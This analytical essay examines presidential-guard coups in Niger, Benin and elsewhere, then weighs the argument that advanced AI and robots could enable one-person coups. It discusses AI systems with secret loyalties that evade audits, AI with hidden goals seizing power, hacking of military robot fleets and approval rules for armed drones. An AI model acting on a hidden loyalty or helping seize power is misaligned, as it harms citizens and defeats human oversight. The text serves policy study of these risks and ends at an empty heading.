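
Tiani had commanded the guard for twelve years, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026) recounts that he and other officers overthrew Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. The guards already surrounded Bazoum, so they could detain him without fighting their way in. Journalists reported at the time that Bazoum planned to dismiss Tiani. If so, Tiani had much the same motive as the mercenaries who commanded the Comorian guard in 1989.

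For a day it was unclear whether the army, which was far larger than the guard, would fight. Bazoum's office said the army was ready to attack, but that evening an air force colonel, flanked by officers from other services, declared on television that Bazoum's government was over. The army's high command accepted the takeover the next day, saying it wanted to prevent a deadly clash between the forces and to protect Bazoum and his family. Singh's Ghanaian officers had similarly cited the harm that fighting would do. Holding the president also protected the guard, because an attack on the palace might have killed him.

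France had about 1,500 soldiers in Niger at the time. The United States had about 1,100, and flew its own drones from a base at Agadez. Neither used force to restore Bazoum, and the West African bloc ECOWAS threatened to intervene but didn't. The foreign drones in the country therefore didn't protect Bazoum, because his allies chose not to use them.

Coups by presidential guards do not always succeed as easily as Niger's did. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, the guard regiment arrested the interim president two days after a commission recommended disbanding the regiment. Army units then marched on the capital from the provinces, and the general leading the coup gave up after about a week. In Mauritania in 2008, the guard commander took power on the day the president tried to dismiss him, and the army went along with it. In both countries, and in Niger if the reports about Tiani are right,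 the guard's leaders acted when they were about to lose their positions. Whether they kept power then depended on how the rest of the army responded.

### The night of 28 August 2026 and the two days after

The most detailed timeline comes from AFP's reporting, reprinted in allAfrica's *'We're Back in Control'* (2026). ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) adds details from witnesses, analysts and diplomats.

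| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around midnight, Friday to Saturday | Gunfire and explosions begin at the airport. A local journalist's video puts the first shots at about 1 a.m. |
| Overnight | Soldiers take Air Base 101, inside the airport complex, and hold other troops hostage. Others try to enter the presidential palace, and the guard pushes them back. |
| Saturday morning | State television goes off the air for just over an hour and returns at about 10 a.m. |
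| Later on Saturday | The defence minister announces that loyal forces have quickly regained control. Two sources say the rebels still hold two barracks. |
| Late afternoon | A few dozen people gather in a square to support the junta. |
| Saturday evening | The presidential guard retakes the air base with Russian help. |
| Sunday | The capital is calm and the authorities remove roadblocks. |

The accounts differ on when the airbase was recaptured and where the uprising began. Reuters' *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny* (2026) dated the recapture to Sunday. The wire reports placed the start of the uprising at the base, but Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) reported that the soldiers first attacked the palace and the television station, then retreated to the base after the guard repelled them.

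Most of the rebels came from the special forces, and some had travelled from the Tillabéri and Dosso regions, where the army is fighting jihadists, according to RFI's *Niger* (2026). State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", as quoted in The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The government has published no overall death toll. Three members of the guard died, and loyal forces killed or arrested dozens of mutineers, according to ABC News' *Niger's junta leader appoints new head of military following mutiny* (2026).

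Several sources confirm that Russia intervened. Its force in Niger, Africa Corps, belongs to the Russian defence ministry, has its headquarters at the airport and is thought to have 200 to 300 people. Russia's ambassador said that Niger had asked for its help, and Niger's military command publicly thanked it, according to Alwihda Info's *Niger : le commandement militaire remercie le Corps africain russe* (2026). ABC News reported that the mutineers outnumbered the guards sent to the base. It is not known whether they also outnumbered the guards at the palace.

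The evidence about drones is thinner. RFI's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) said the Russians had "reportedly" used kamikaze drones, which explode on hitting their target, to force some of the rebels to surrender. The analysts quoted by ABC News mentioned only ground and aerial support. The law firm Steptoe wrote in a risk assessment that the Russians had relied on such drones, but it gave no source, so this may only repeat earlier reports. Nobody has published the type or number of drones, or how the Russians controlled them, and nothing shows that they were autonomous.

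### Planned coup or sudden mutiny

The defence ministry blamed a "spontaneous outburst" by soldiers who had broken military rules. Yvan Guichaoua told RFI that he leaned towards calling it an attempted coup, because plotters have targeted the palace, the television station and the airport in many earlier coups. Pape Ibrahima Kane, a Senegalese governance expert, was certain that it was a coup attempt (Cascais and Barry, 2026, *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military*). AFP's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) left the question open because the mutineers had never made a public statement.

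The government has undermined its own account of a spontaneous revolt by blaming foreign governments for it. According to The Sahel Brief's *Sahel Morning Brief* (2026), it accused France in September of leading a "vast network of connivance" behind the revolt, and France called the accusation "pure fantasy". A captain on state television also named Benin, Ivory Coast and Chad, without offering evidence.

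The soldiers who came from Tillabéri and Dosso must have made some plans, but hundreds of people are unlikely to have kept a detailed plot secret. If each person had a 3 per cent chance of exposing the plot, as in the earlier secrecy calculation, a plot of 200 would stay secret only 0.2 per cent of the time. Perhaps a small group planned the attacks and the other soldiers learned of them late, or joined because they shared the same grievances. The uprising would then be both a coup attempt and, for many participants, a mutiny. The attack on the palace is the best evidence that at least some of them meant to remove Tiani.

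### Whether the Russians saved Tiani

In AP's *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector*, analysts said the fight at the base could have gone either way until the Russians stepped in. Kane went further, saying the junta would have fallen without them. Cascais and Barry thought Russian help was probably decisive in ending the revolt so quickly, but noted that the presidential guard and other loyal forces also did much of the fighting.

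Another explanation is that the rebels failed to win over the rest of the army. RFI reported that they hoped other units would join them and that none did. Guichaoua said that the palace was too well defended, and that many in the army were waiting to see what happened. There were rumours during the day that some units might change sides. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Niger Coup* says that one battalion reportedly refused to assault the air base.

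The rebels may have lost support by staying silent. Their television blackout was short, and they announced neither a leader nor a programme, so other commanders had little reason to think anyone else was joining.

The two explanations are compatible if the Russians mattered mainly because they ended the siege before other units made up their minds. As an invented example, suppose ten undecided units each had a 2 per cent chance per hour of joining the rebels, independently of the others. The chance that none had joined would be about 30 per cent after 6 hours, 9 per cent after 12 and 3 per cent after 18. Even a small force would be very valuable to the ruler if it ended the siege early.

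But the rebels held the base for most of a day and nobody joined them, so the true chance was probably lower than that. This counts against Kane's certainty that Tiani would have fallen, but it doesn't show that Tiani was safe, because a single defection could have led to others.

If the reports about drones are accurate, the drones may have replaced the infantry Tiani could not get. When soldiers refuse to storm a base full of their comrades, a ruler may be unable to retake it, but a few foreigners with armed drones can attack it without those soldiers. The guard seems to have held the palace against the first assault without Russian help, so the drones would have helped it only afterwards, in defeating the mutiny.

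### Why soldiers from the front turned on a military ruler

Tiani had justified his own coup by saying that Bazoum was losing the war against the jihadists. The war has gone much worse since then. Janes recorded 1,266 deaths in the security forces between the 2023 coup and July 2026, an average of 33 a month, up from 9 a month in the three years before 2023. An attack at Inatès in June 2026 killed 51 soldiers, according to Al Jazeera Centre for Studies, and another killed at least 18 in the Dosso region about a week before the revolt.

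Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of coups, describes a feedback loop in an article republished by allAfrica. A junta takes power promising to win a war, then concentrates power in a few senior officers while the war gets worse. Junior officers and soldiers bear most of the losses but have little say in how the army fights, and their anger at the conduct of the war turns against the government. The junta finds it harder to hold the army together as the war goes on.

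Several warnings preceded the revolt of August 2026. In 2025 soldiers at Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and shortages, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. That June the garrisons at Téra and Filingué refused to go on missions, according to Janes. The soldiers at Téra demanded better weapons, regular pay and plenty of ammunition, and those at Filingué wanted air support. In July 2026 another unit refused to leave Niamey for the front. Troops from Téra reportedly took part in the revolt the following month.

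Low pay is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Most soldiers earn less than $170 a month, which is still more than the country's 2022 median wage of about $132. Soldiers also resent the presidential guard, which has had the best equipment and the safest postings since 2023. De Bruin linked such resentment to the creation of new forces, but Niger's guard was an old force that had begun to receive more.

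The war has not brought down the juntas in Mali or Burkina Faso, so the loop Ben Hammou describes makes a revolt more likely but does not ensure that it succeeds. This matches Bell and Sudduth's findings on wartime coup attempts. Drones can interrupt the loop in the capital but not end it. If the reports are right, soldiers who had long complained of too little air support at the front faced Russian drones in Niamey.

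### What the junta has changed

Tiani first appeared in public on 4 September. A week later he replaced the armed forces chief, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, with General Mamane Sani Kiaou, and gave no reason. Barmou had held the post since the 2023 coup. Kiaou had commanded the land army and overseen operations in Tillabéri and in Diffa, in the south-east, so Tiani may have appointed him to reassure the troops at the front. Tiani also named a new head of the land army the same day, according to allAfrica's *Le général Mamane Sani Kiaou, nouveau chef d'état-major des armées (officiel)* (2026).

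The authorities also detained a former defence minister, Kalla Moutari. The journalist Moussa Kaka disappeared after leaving his office on 31 August and was still missing on 4 September, The Sahel Brief reported. The junta had released little information about the revolt. After complaining of an "informational vacuum" and online rumours, the government summoned the heads of the country's media on 3 September and issued a code of conduct.

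This is a fairly limited purge of the high command. Mali, by comparison, arrested two generals and more than 50 other military personnel after a reported coup attempt in August 2025. The researcher Alex Thurston, quoted by allAfrica, thinks Tiani does not want to look afraid. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies says Tiani also has reason to be cautious because he needs the units he distrusts to fight the jihadists. It still expects more purges, a stronger guard and more troops around Niamey, which would weaken the front.

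Janes expects officers to attempt another coup in the medium to long term, because the junta has done little about their grievances. Steptoe thinks the junta is very unlikely to fall in the next year or two as long as Russia keeps supporting it. Both could be right, since Russian support may do more to defeat coup attempts than to prevent them.

### Benin and the use of crewed aircraft

Benin, on Niger's southern border, had faced a coup attempt almost nine months earlier. On 7 December 2025, soldiers led by Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Benin's Republican Guard held them off at Talon's residence, and the government asked Nigeria for help. Nigeria's presidency said it sent fighter jets to help drive the plotters from the television station and a military camp where they had regrouped. France provided surveillance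 and logistical support. By the evening, Talon had said on television that the situation was under control.

In both Niger and Benin, the guard protected the ruler, and foreign air power then helped defeat soldiers who held a base. Benin's plotters did announce their takeover, but the army did not join them. The Nigerian aircraft had pilots, so a ruler can get this kind of help without drones.

Small drones may still have advantages over jets. They need no runway, which matters when the rebels hold the airport, and a force already in the city can use them within hours. Algeria sent Niger four Su-30 fighters, which landed on 30 August, according to The Sahel Brief. By most accounts, loyal forces had already retaken the base the evening before. Algeria's defence ministry said it had sent the jets at Niger's request to help counter attempts to destabilise the country (APS, *On instructions of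 President Tebboune, Algeria dispatches two fighter jet patrols*), while Niger's state media described the delivery as planned cooperation.

### Fewer soldiers, but foreign ones

In Niamey, the ruler needed few people to cooperate. The guard had to keep fighting, a few hundred Russians had to join it, and most of the army only had to stay out. The rebels had to bring together soldiers from several garrisons and then persuade others to join them. Armed drones would increase the ruler's advantage by giving each loyal person more firepower.

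The case is less informative about whether plotters are likely to be caught. In August, rebels from two regions reached the capital and took its main air base, so the junta either had no warning or failed to act on it, and drones did not make up for the poor intelligence. The base should also have been on alert, since jihadists had attacked the airport in January and June. Crisis Group's *Islamic State Assault on Niger Airport Tests Military Rulers* describes gunmen moving around the site for nearly an hour in January before Nigerien and Russian troops repelled them.

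The revolt may have changed what uncommitted units will expect next time. Nathaniel Powell, an analyst at Oxford Analytica, told AP that a foreign force has no local interests competing for its loyalty, and that plotters may be deterred if they think it is stronger than their own army. Officers in Niger have now seen the Russians fight for Tiani, so they have good reason to expect it again. But a battalion also reportedly refused to fight for him, and that refusal would matter more to them if the Russians left.

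This protection makes Tiani dependent on Russia. Timbuktu Institute's *Mutiny of 29 August in Niger* (2026) points out that his government bases its legitimacy partly on sovereignty over its own security. Using foreigners against Nigerien soldiers could also cause resentment. The analyst Kiria Borak warns in New Lines Magazine's *The Real Coup in Niger Was Algeria's* (2026) that Africa Corps causes resentment whenever it fights the citizens of its host country.

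A second protector would make Tiani less dependent on the first. Suppose the guard defeats a revolt half the time alone and 90 per cent of the time with foreign help. With one protector who is 70 per cent likely to come, Tiani survives 78 per cent of revolts. With two, who decide independently and either of whom is enough, he survives about 86 per cent. Algeria could play this role, but its constitution restricts sending troops abroad, and its jets did not fire in August. Steptoe notes that Mali and Burkina Faso sent no forces despite a mutual-defence agreement with Niger, which had reportedly asked Burkina Faso for help.

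The Russians also have other rulers to protect. AP puts their total number in Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso at 1,700 to 2,000. They were helping to defend Mali's junta only months before the revolt in Niamey. If two of these governments were in danger at once, Moscow would decide which to help first.

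## A security force made of machines: the argument over a one-person coup

The Nigerien and Russian soldiers who fought for Tiani could have refused. If machines did all the fighting, a ruler or a plotter might need only the consent of whoever controlled the machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. No one has staged such a coup or built the machines it would need.

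### Why it matters that soldiers can refuse

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over institutions, security forces restrain a government in two ways. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the people they come from. Soviet coup plotters called off their assault in 1991 because they doubted that their soldiers would obey, and Tunisia's army stood aside in 2011.

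Neither rulers nor their opponents can count on soldiers to refuse orders. Security forces in Uganda and Iran killed fellow citizens in January 2026. Rulers stack their forces with loyalists partly because they expect fewer refusals. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore remove a restraint that works only some of the time.

In March 2016 the researcher Heather Roff applied this reasoning to autonomous weapons on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva. Roff drew on a theory that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support keeps them in office. A ruler who could automate repression would have less need to reward this coalition and could frighten its members instead. Roff accepted that rulers also need bureaucracies and that people might eventually rise up. But Roff argued that every past dictator had relied on other people to terrorise the population,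 so there is little precedent for what a ruler without that need could do.

In *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (December 2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that remotely piloted drones already reduce the number of people a ruler has to persuade to fire on their fellow citizens. He can have the drones flown from a few central sites where his most loyal followers supervise the crews, so he has to persuade far fewer people. They cited research showing that autocrats are especially likely to seek armed drones, and quoted Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, who expected regimes that distrust their own people to "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions".

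### The scenario of 2025

Forethought assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to fully replace soldiers. It acknowledges that the AI of early 2025 was far less capable. It focuses on the countries that develop the most advanced AI, above all the United States, partly because whoever seized power there might dominate the rest of the world. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies.

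The scenario has three risk factors, called singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. An AI system has a singular loyalty if its makers openly build it to put the orders of one person or a small group above the law. This could happen without a plot. An army in a hurry might buy robots that obey both the law and the president, without settling which takes priority when they conflict.

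A system with a secret loyalty appears to serve an institution but serves someone else, such as the head of the company that made it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments with small language models in which auditors who questioned a secretly loyal model without knowing whom it favoured could rarely tell it from an ordinary one.

Exclusive access means a few people have much better AI than everybody else. If all sides had equally good AI, they could keep one another in check. But a small group whose AI was far better at strategy or hacking might outmanoeuvre a government before anyone understood what the group was doing.

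These conditions could lead to a military coup by four routes. The table's last column applies each route to a fragile state, which the scenario does not do.

| Route | In the scenario | In a state that imports its weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | The machines obey one leader, even when the order is illegal | The most likely route, because courts and parliaments seldom control what the president buys |
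| Secret loyalties | Somebody outside the chain of command gave the machines a hidden allegiance | The buyer lacks the experts to check and has to trust the seller |
| Hacking | An attacker disables some machines and takes over others | More dangerous if the whole fleet is one model with the same flaws |
| Rapid, secret build-up | Automated factories produce a private army before anyone can react | The least likely route, because the country has no such factories |

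Every route except the secret build-up requires an army that already uses autonomous weapons widely. But AI could also help with an ordinary coup. In one of Forethought's examples, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military consults and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. This serves the same purpose as the plotters' radio announcement in Singh's theory, and would be more persuasive if other officers trusted the adviser more than a phone call to a colleague.

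### How far machines had replaced soldiers by late 2026

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what military robots can do. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 25,143 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, more than three times as many as in January, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). Some also fight, including a single robot with a machine gun that defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025 (Small Wars Journal, *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could*, 2026). In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot, probably the first time this had happened in any war, according to the Lowy Institute.

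These robots still do little fighting. In one Ukrainian brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation and 2 per cent involve combat (Bidochko, 2026, *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*). Mines, small drones and lost connections often destroy the machines. Ukraine lost six robots trying to rescue one trapped soldier before a seventh brought him back. In the autumn of 2026, it sent 28 armed robots to attack Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

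Even a successful attack by robots takes many people. Near the city of Kupiansk, Ukraine's National Guard destroyed a Russian position and killed about ten soldiers without sending anyone onto the battlefield. The unit stressed that dozens of planners, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists had made the attack possible (quoted in Khomenko, *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video*). A Ukrainian officer told Deccan Herald that results still depend on how well the commander, staff and operators are trained.

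People pilot most of these machines remotely, although software helps to aim them. The model that defended the junction has a top speed of 7 kilometres an hour and needs a satellite, mobile-phone or radio connection to its operator, according to the Ukrainian outlet razomua.media. Some aerial drones can finish attacking a target their operator has chosen even after losing the connection. Weapons that find their own targets also exist, but for narrow tasks. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, looks for radar signals and dives at their source.

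Identifying the enemy would be much harder for an autonomous weapon in a coup than in a conventional war, because the two sides wear the same uniforms and drive the same vehicles, and a unit may change sides during the day. Somebody would have to keep telling the machines who the enemy was.

Machines have replaced even less of what police do. Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot in July 2016, but it was remotely piloted (CNAS, *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?*, 2016). Even when cameras identify a protester, officers usually still have to make the arrest.

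### An army that comes from abroad

A fragile state would have to import its robots, along with their software, ammunition and spare parts. In the original scenario, the president and the head of the AI company usually live in the same country, under the same laws. In a fragile state, the company would be foreign, and its government might also be the ruler's protector. So more people could give the decisive order, and some of them would be beyond the reach of the country's courts and soldiers.

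| Who gives the order | Is a coup easier? | Is a self-coup easier? |
|---|---|---|
| The president | No, it is harder while he controls the machines | Yes, much easier |
| The operators' commander | Yes | Only if the commander agrees |
| The supplier | Yes, for plotters it favours | Yes, unless the supplier objects |
| A foreign patron | Yes, if it abandons the ruler | Yes, if it approves |
| An intruder | Yes, mainly by disabling the ruler's machines | Slightly |

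These judgements are inferences, since no state has a force like this. They also depend on the machines working, which is an optimistic assumption in 2026.

### The president and the operators' commander

To carry out a self-coup today, a president needs officers willing to enforce his orders. He would not need them if his security force were made of machines that obeyed only him. A coup against him would also be harder, because every officer would know that the machines would not change sides.

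However, a force that obeys one person is only as secure as that person. If the president has a stroke, as Bongo did, or his guards detain him, as Bazoum's did, somebody else may start giving orders in his name. Such a force could therefore make the president a more valuable captive and give the few people around him more power than any general.

The machines' loyalty might also fail. Rulers keep officers in line partly by threatening punishment, but Veitch (2025) points out in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI does not respond to sanctions, and argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of it. Forethought warns that AI systems with hidden goals of their own might help someone seize power and later seize it themselves. Neither argument shows that machines would be less reliable than generals, who have betrayed many rulers. But unlike with generals,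 rulers have almost no experience judging whether machines are reliable.

As long as people still operate the weapons, their commander is in much the same position as Tiani was when he ran Niger's presidential guard. This commander could stage a coup more easily than an ordinary colonel, because few subordinates would have to agree or could reveal the plot. The president could not carry out a self-coup without the commander, who could refuse or demand a lot in return.

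More autonomous machines would need fewer operators, and the operators' commander might become less important. Power would then shift to whoever can change the list of people authorized to command the machines. In a country with few software engineers, that person could be a junior technician or a foreign contractor.

### The supplier and the foreign patron

Abiy experienced supplier control when the Emirati drone strikes stopped. Robots could strengthen this control, because many depend on communications that somebody else runs. Some Ukrainian ground robots use Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Ukraine could keep fighting with its soldiers and other weapons, but a ruler who had replaced most of his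 soldiers with robots would have much less to fall back on.

A supplier could decide the outcome of a coup by disabling the ruler's machines while it was under way. The ruler would lose their firepower and, perhaps more importantly, officers who saw the machines standing idle would suspect that his foreign backers had abandoned him.

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), people at the companies that build an automated military are among those who might take it over. In a fragile state, they would still need someone to run the government, so they would probably look for a local politician to put in office, as Denard did in the Comoros.

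Suppliers also have a commercial reason not to betray a customer openly, because other governments would stop buying from them. This protects a ruler less against covert methods. A company can deliberately delay a delivery and blame the weather, and the ruler may never learn the truth.

A supplier could prevent a self-coup if it had built the machines to refuse certain orders, or if it threatened to withdraw support. But many suppliers would have no reason to object, and a president who expected one to interfere could buy from another.

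A foreign patron could pressure the supplier, or send its own crews as the Emirates did in Ethiopia. Foreign crews are less likely than local soldiers to refuse an order out of sympathy. Politicians and officers in another country would then be best placed to stop the operation.

Whether the patron makes a coup easier depends on whether it still supports the current ruler. It could help him cancel an election one year and help his rivals remove him the next. Machines would make it easier for the patron to switch sides, since it would not have to win over a local guard first.

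### Hackers

An intruder who took control of the machines would gain more than one who destroyed them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about wars between states, where a cyberattack could transfer a country's military power to its enemy. The same could happen inside a country if the intruder worked with local plotters.

An enemy may disrupt or capture the connection between a remotely piloted weapon and its operator. Autonomous weapons don't need that connection, as the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes. But a weapon without one is harder for its rightful owners to call back, and its software may still have flaws. Small armies often buy a single model, so one flaw could affect every machine they own.

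By late 2026 AI had come closer to the 2025 scenario in hacking than in replacing infantry. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute showed that the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own and carry out multi-stage attacks. This led to a new version of the argument about small groups, that if a model can do the work of a team of experts, fewer people are needed to cause serious disruption at a critical moment, and fewer could leak the plan.

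A coup by hacking is more plausible if the plotters disable the ruler's machines than if they try to command them. To use a captured fleet, they would have to keep control of it for hours or days while its owners tried to get it back. They would also need people on the ground and an army willing to accept the takeover. But disabling the fleet might be enough if the ruler had dismissed most of his infantry. A ruler who relies on both soldiers and machines is safer from hackers than one who relies on machines alone.

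Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic gave Mythos to companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase so they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. A fragile state benefits if it uses software these companies have repaired and installs the updates. But it has little say in who gets such help, because a foreign company decides.

Hacking would help less in a self-coup, because a president usually commands the armed forces already. It would matter mainly where another institution controlled some of the machines. In one of Forethought's examples, a president hacks his own army's robots to impose martial law after the legislature opposes him.

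### Holding the capital and holding the country

One objection to the scenario is that a force able to seize a capital may be unable to hold a country. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2016 that drones, like other aircraft, can't hold territory on their own. The robot that defended a junction for 45 days shows that ground machines can hold at least a small area, but it had constant help from an operator and from drones overhead.

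Breakdowns make the problem worse. Suppose a junta needs 80 working robots to hold the main sites in a capital and has imported 200. At any time 60 per cent of them work, while the rest are charging or waiting for repair, so the junta starts with 120. If it loses 2 per cent of the remaining fleet each day and receives no replacements, it has fewer than 80 working robots after about three weeks.

Breakdowns after three weeks might not stop a coup, since a coup usually counts as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. The junta would have those three weeks to persuade the army and foreign governments to accept it. If they did, soldiers could replace the robots and shipments could resume. The army and foreign governments would still decide the outcome, but the junta would already be in the palace, and resisting it would be more dangerous.

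The rest of the country would be harder to control. Mali's government has drones and still lost Kidal to rebels in April 2026. Governing also takes workers, as the strike against Denard's mercenaries showed in 1989. Forethought expects AI workers to make strikes much less effective. Its prediction is more plausible for office work in a rich country than for ports, clinics and schools in a poor one, which would have to import the machines and power them. But a ruler whose income comes from a mine or an oilfield may not care much if schools close.

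### The people who could still refuse

Present-day robots need crews, so some people can still refuse an illegal order. Whether partial automation preserves much of the old restraint on rulers may depend on who gets those jobs. In an invented example, a president orders his forces to close parliament. With ordinary soldiers, he needs at least eight of ten company commanders to obey. With a partly automated force, he needs only three people, but all three must obey.

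| Force | Who has to obey | Chance that each obeys | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soldiers | 8 of 10 commanders | 70% | 38% |
| Partly automated, ordinary officers | All 3 | 70% | 34% |
| Partly automated, president's relatives | All 3 | 95% | 86% |
| Fully automated | Nobody | – | 100%, if the machines work |

Cutting the number of people from ten to three helps the president because almost any ruler can find three devoted relatives, but few can find enough to command a whole army. The smaller number does not help on its own, because each of the three can now stop the operation.

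A reader's comment on Roff's 2016 Duck of Minerva post made a similar point about riot-control robots. The robots would have few operators, working in a small number of places where digital records could show what each of them did and a few armed loyalists could watch over many unarmed operators. These operators would find it harder to refuse orders than soldiers, who have their own weapons.

The example treats each decision as independent, but one colonel's public refusal may encourage others, and soldiers in the street can see how frightened or angry the crowd is. Three relatives in a control room would have less contact with the crowd or with others who might refuse.

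### Whether other states would intervene

Foreign states are a greater obstacle to a coup in a fragile state than in the original scenario. A junta in a small country would face many outside powers strong enough to stop it, whereas a group that took over the United States with advanced AI might face none.

Foreign forces helped to defeat plotters in the Comoros and Benin, but nobody used force to restore President Bazoum in Niger. Foreign governments seem more willing to act when the ruler is still free and some local forces are still fighting. A machine force that won within hours would leave them little time to intervene.

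If the machines were imported, foreign governments could also press the supplier to stop repairs or cut off communications, a much smaller commitment than sending commandos. But this would work only if they had influence over the supplier. If the machines came from a power that supported the coup, the junta's dependence on that power would protect it, and anyone who intervened would risk a conflict with that power.

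### What a few battalions have done

Machines could become dangerous long before they could replace a whole army, because a small force can be enough for a coup. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, and Denard took the Comoros in 1978 with at most 50 men. The objections about holding territory and keeping robots running apply less to a small force with a short task.

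But the battalions in those coups supplied evidence of support as well as weapons. When a battalion joins a coup, other officers learn that some of their colleagues have changed sides, and they may expect more to follow. Robots in front of the palace show only that somebody controls them. Commanders in other garrisons might even conclude that the plotters used machines because no soldiers would join them.

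This matters because officers in 2026 would have good reason to doubt that the machines could defeat every unit that resisted. They have seen footage of robots breaking down or driving onto mines. A single plotter with a fleet of robots could therefore have more firepower than many successful coup leaders had and still fail because the rest of the army expected the fleet to lose.

A president attempting a self-coup would have less persuading to do, because he is already in office and most officers obey him by habit. He needs them only to stay in their barracks while the machines do what soldiers might refuse to do. For at least the next several years, loyal machines are likely to help a sitting president overstep the law more than they help a lone plotter remove one.

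## Rules on who may command military AI

Someone has to decide in advance which orders a military AI will refuse and who can override a refusal, whereas human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order without anyone having planned for it. After describing a one-person coup scenario, Forethought listed safeguards for AI developers and governments, which it said it had written for democracies. These safeguards depend on independent courts, a legislature able to check the executive, and AI companies that the state can regulate, and a fragile state may have none of these.

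### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One safeguard is to build AI that obeys the law and won't help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Developers would write these rules into the published documents that describe how a model should behave, and several independent teams would test whether they could get the model to break them. This would mainly protect against singular loyalty, since a robot built this way would refuse a president's unlawful order to close parliament.

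Some companies already publish rules like this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Legitimacy under the constitution depends on how people gain power, whether courts, elections and the press can still check them, and whether they act openly. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using its models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. But these documents describe how companies intend their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the US military uses specialised ones.

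In a fragile state, it may be unclear which orders are lawful. When soldiers mutinied in Niamey in August 2026, a military AI built to follow the law would first have had to decide whether General Tiani, who had taken power in a coup, could lawfully command it. Courts may not settle such questions. Turkey's courts kept convicting users of the messaging app ByLock after the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against such convictions, so an AI told to obey the courts would have had to choose which court to obey.

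A president can also change the law before breaking with democracy. If a friendly constitutional court approves his emergency decree, an AI that follows the law as written may help him enforce it. Requiring AI to follow the law would therefore stop a clumsy self-coup more reliably than a well-prepared one. Anthropic's broader test of legitimacy might rule out both, but a foreign company's judgment would then help decide who governs the country.

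A military AI system that stops working when it is unclear who may command it favors whichever side has more soldiers nearby, which in the first hours of a coup may be the plotters.

### Three officials and two arrests

Forethought also recommends that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, a country might require its president, defence minister and chief justice to approve any use of armed drones in the capital. But if plotters began a coup by arresting the minister and the chief justice, the president could not get the approvals needed to use the drones against them.

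The president is free but can't use the drones. The plotters can't use them either, because they haven't captured the president, so soldiers will decide the fight. If the government had relied on the drones because it had few loyal soldiers, the safeguard has left it without the force it depended on.

Other rules would work differently, as the table shows. It assumes that each captive has a 60 per cent chance of giving in to the plotters. The last column covers an ordinary day without arrests, when the president wants to use the drones unlawfully and each of the other officials has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing. The table also assumes that all these decisions are independent.

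| Who must approve | Can the officials who are still free use the drones? | Chance that the plotters can use them | Chance that the president can use them unlawfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | Yes | 84% | 100% |
| Any 2 of 3 | No | 36% | 75% |
| All 3 | No | 0% | 25% |
| Any 3 of 7 | Yes | 0% | 89% |

The last rule, which lets any three of the seven officials act together, handles the arrests best. Five officials are still free, so three of them can give orders, and the plotters hold only two. But on an ordinary day the president needs only two of the other six officials to agree. The rule requiring all three officials to agree protects best against the president, but it fails as soon as any of them is arrested. The choice depends on whether a coup or a self-coup is the greater danger.

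The 50 per cent assumption is optimistic for a state where the president appoints the other two officials. If each agreed to unlawful orders 80 per cent of the time, even the unanimous rule would let him act unlawfully in 64 per cent of attempts.

A country that requires the president and two other officials to approve orders to its military AI could let deputies replace missing officials. But the president might arrest the other two and then ask for replacements, and a computer that checks approvals would treat this the same as a real emergency. Whoever certifies that an official is missing would become very powerful.

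These rules work only if the weapon itself checks the approvals. Human crews fly most of today's armed drones, and a crew that joined a coup could ignore any rule the drone did not enforce.

### Several suppliers and outside audits

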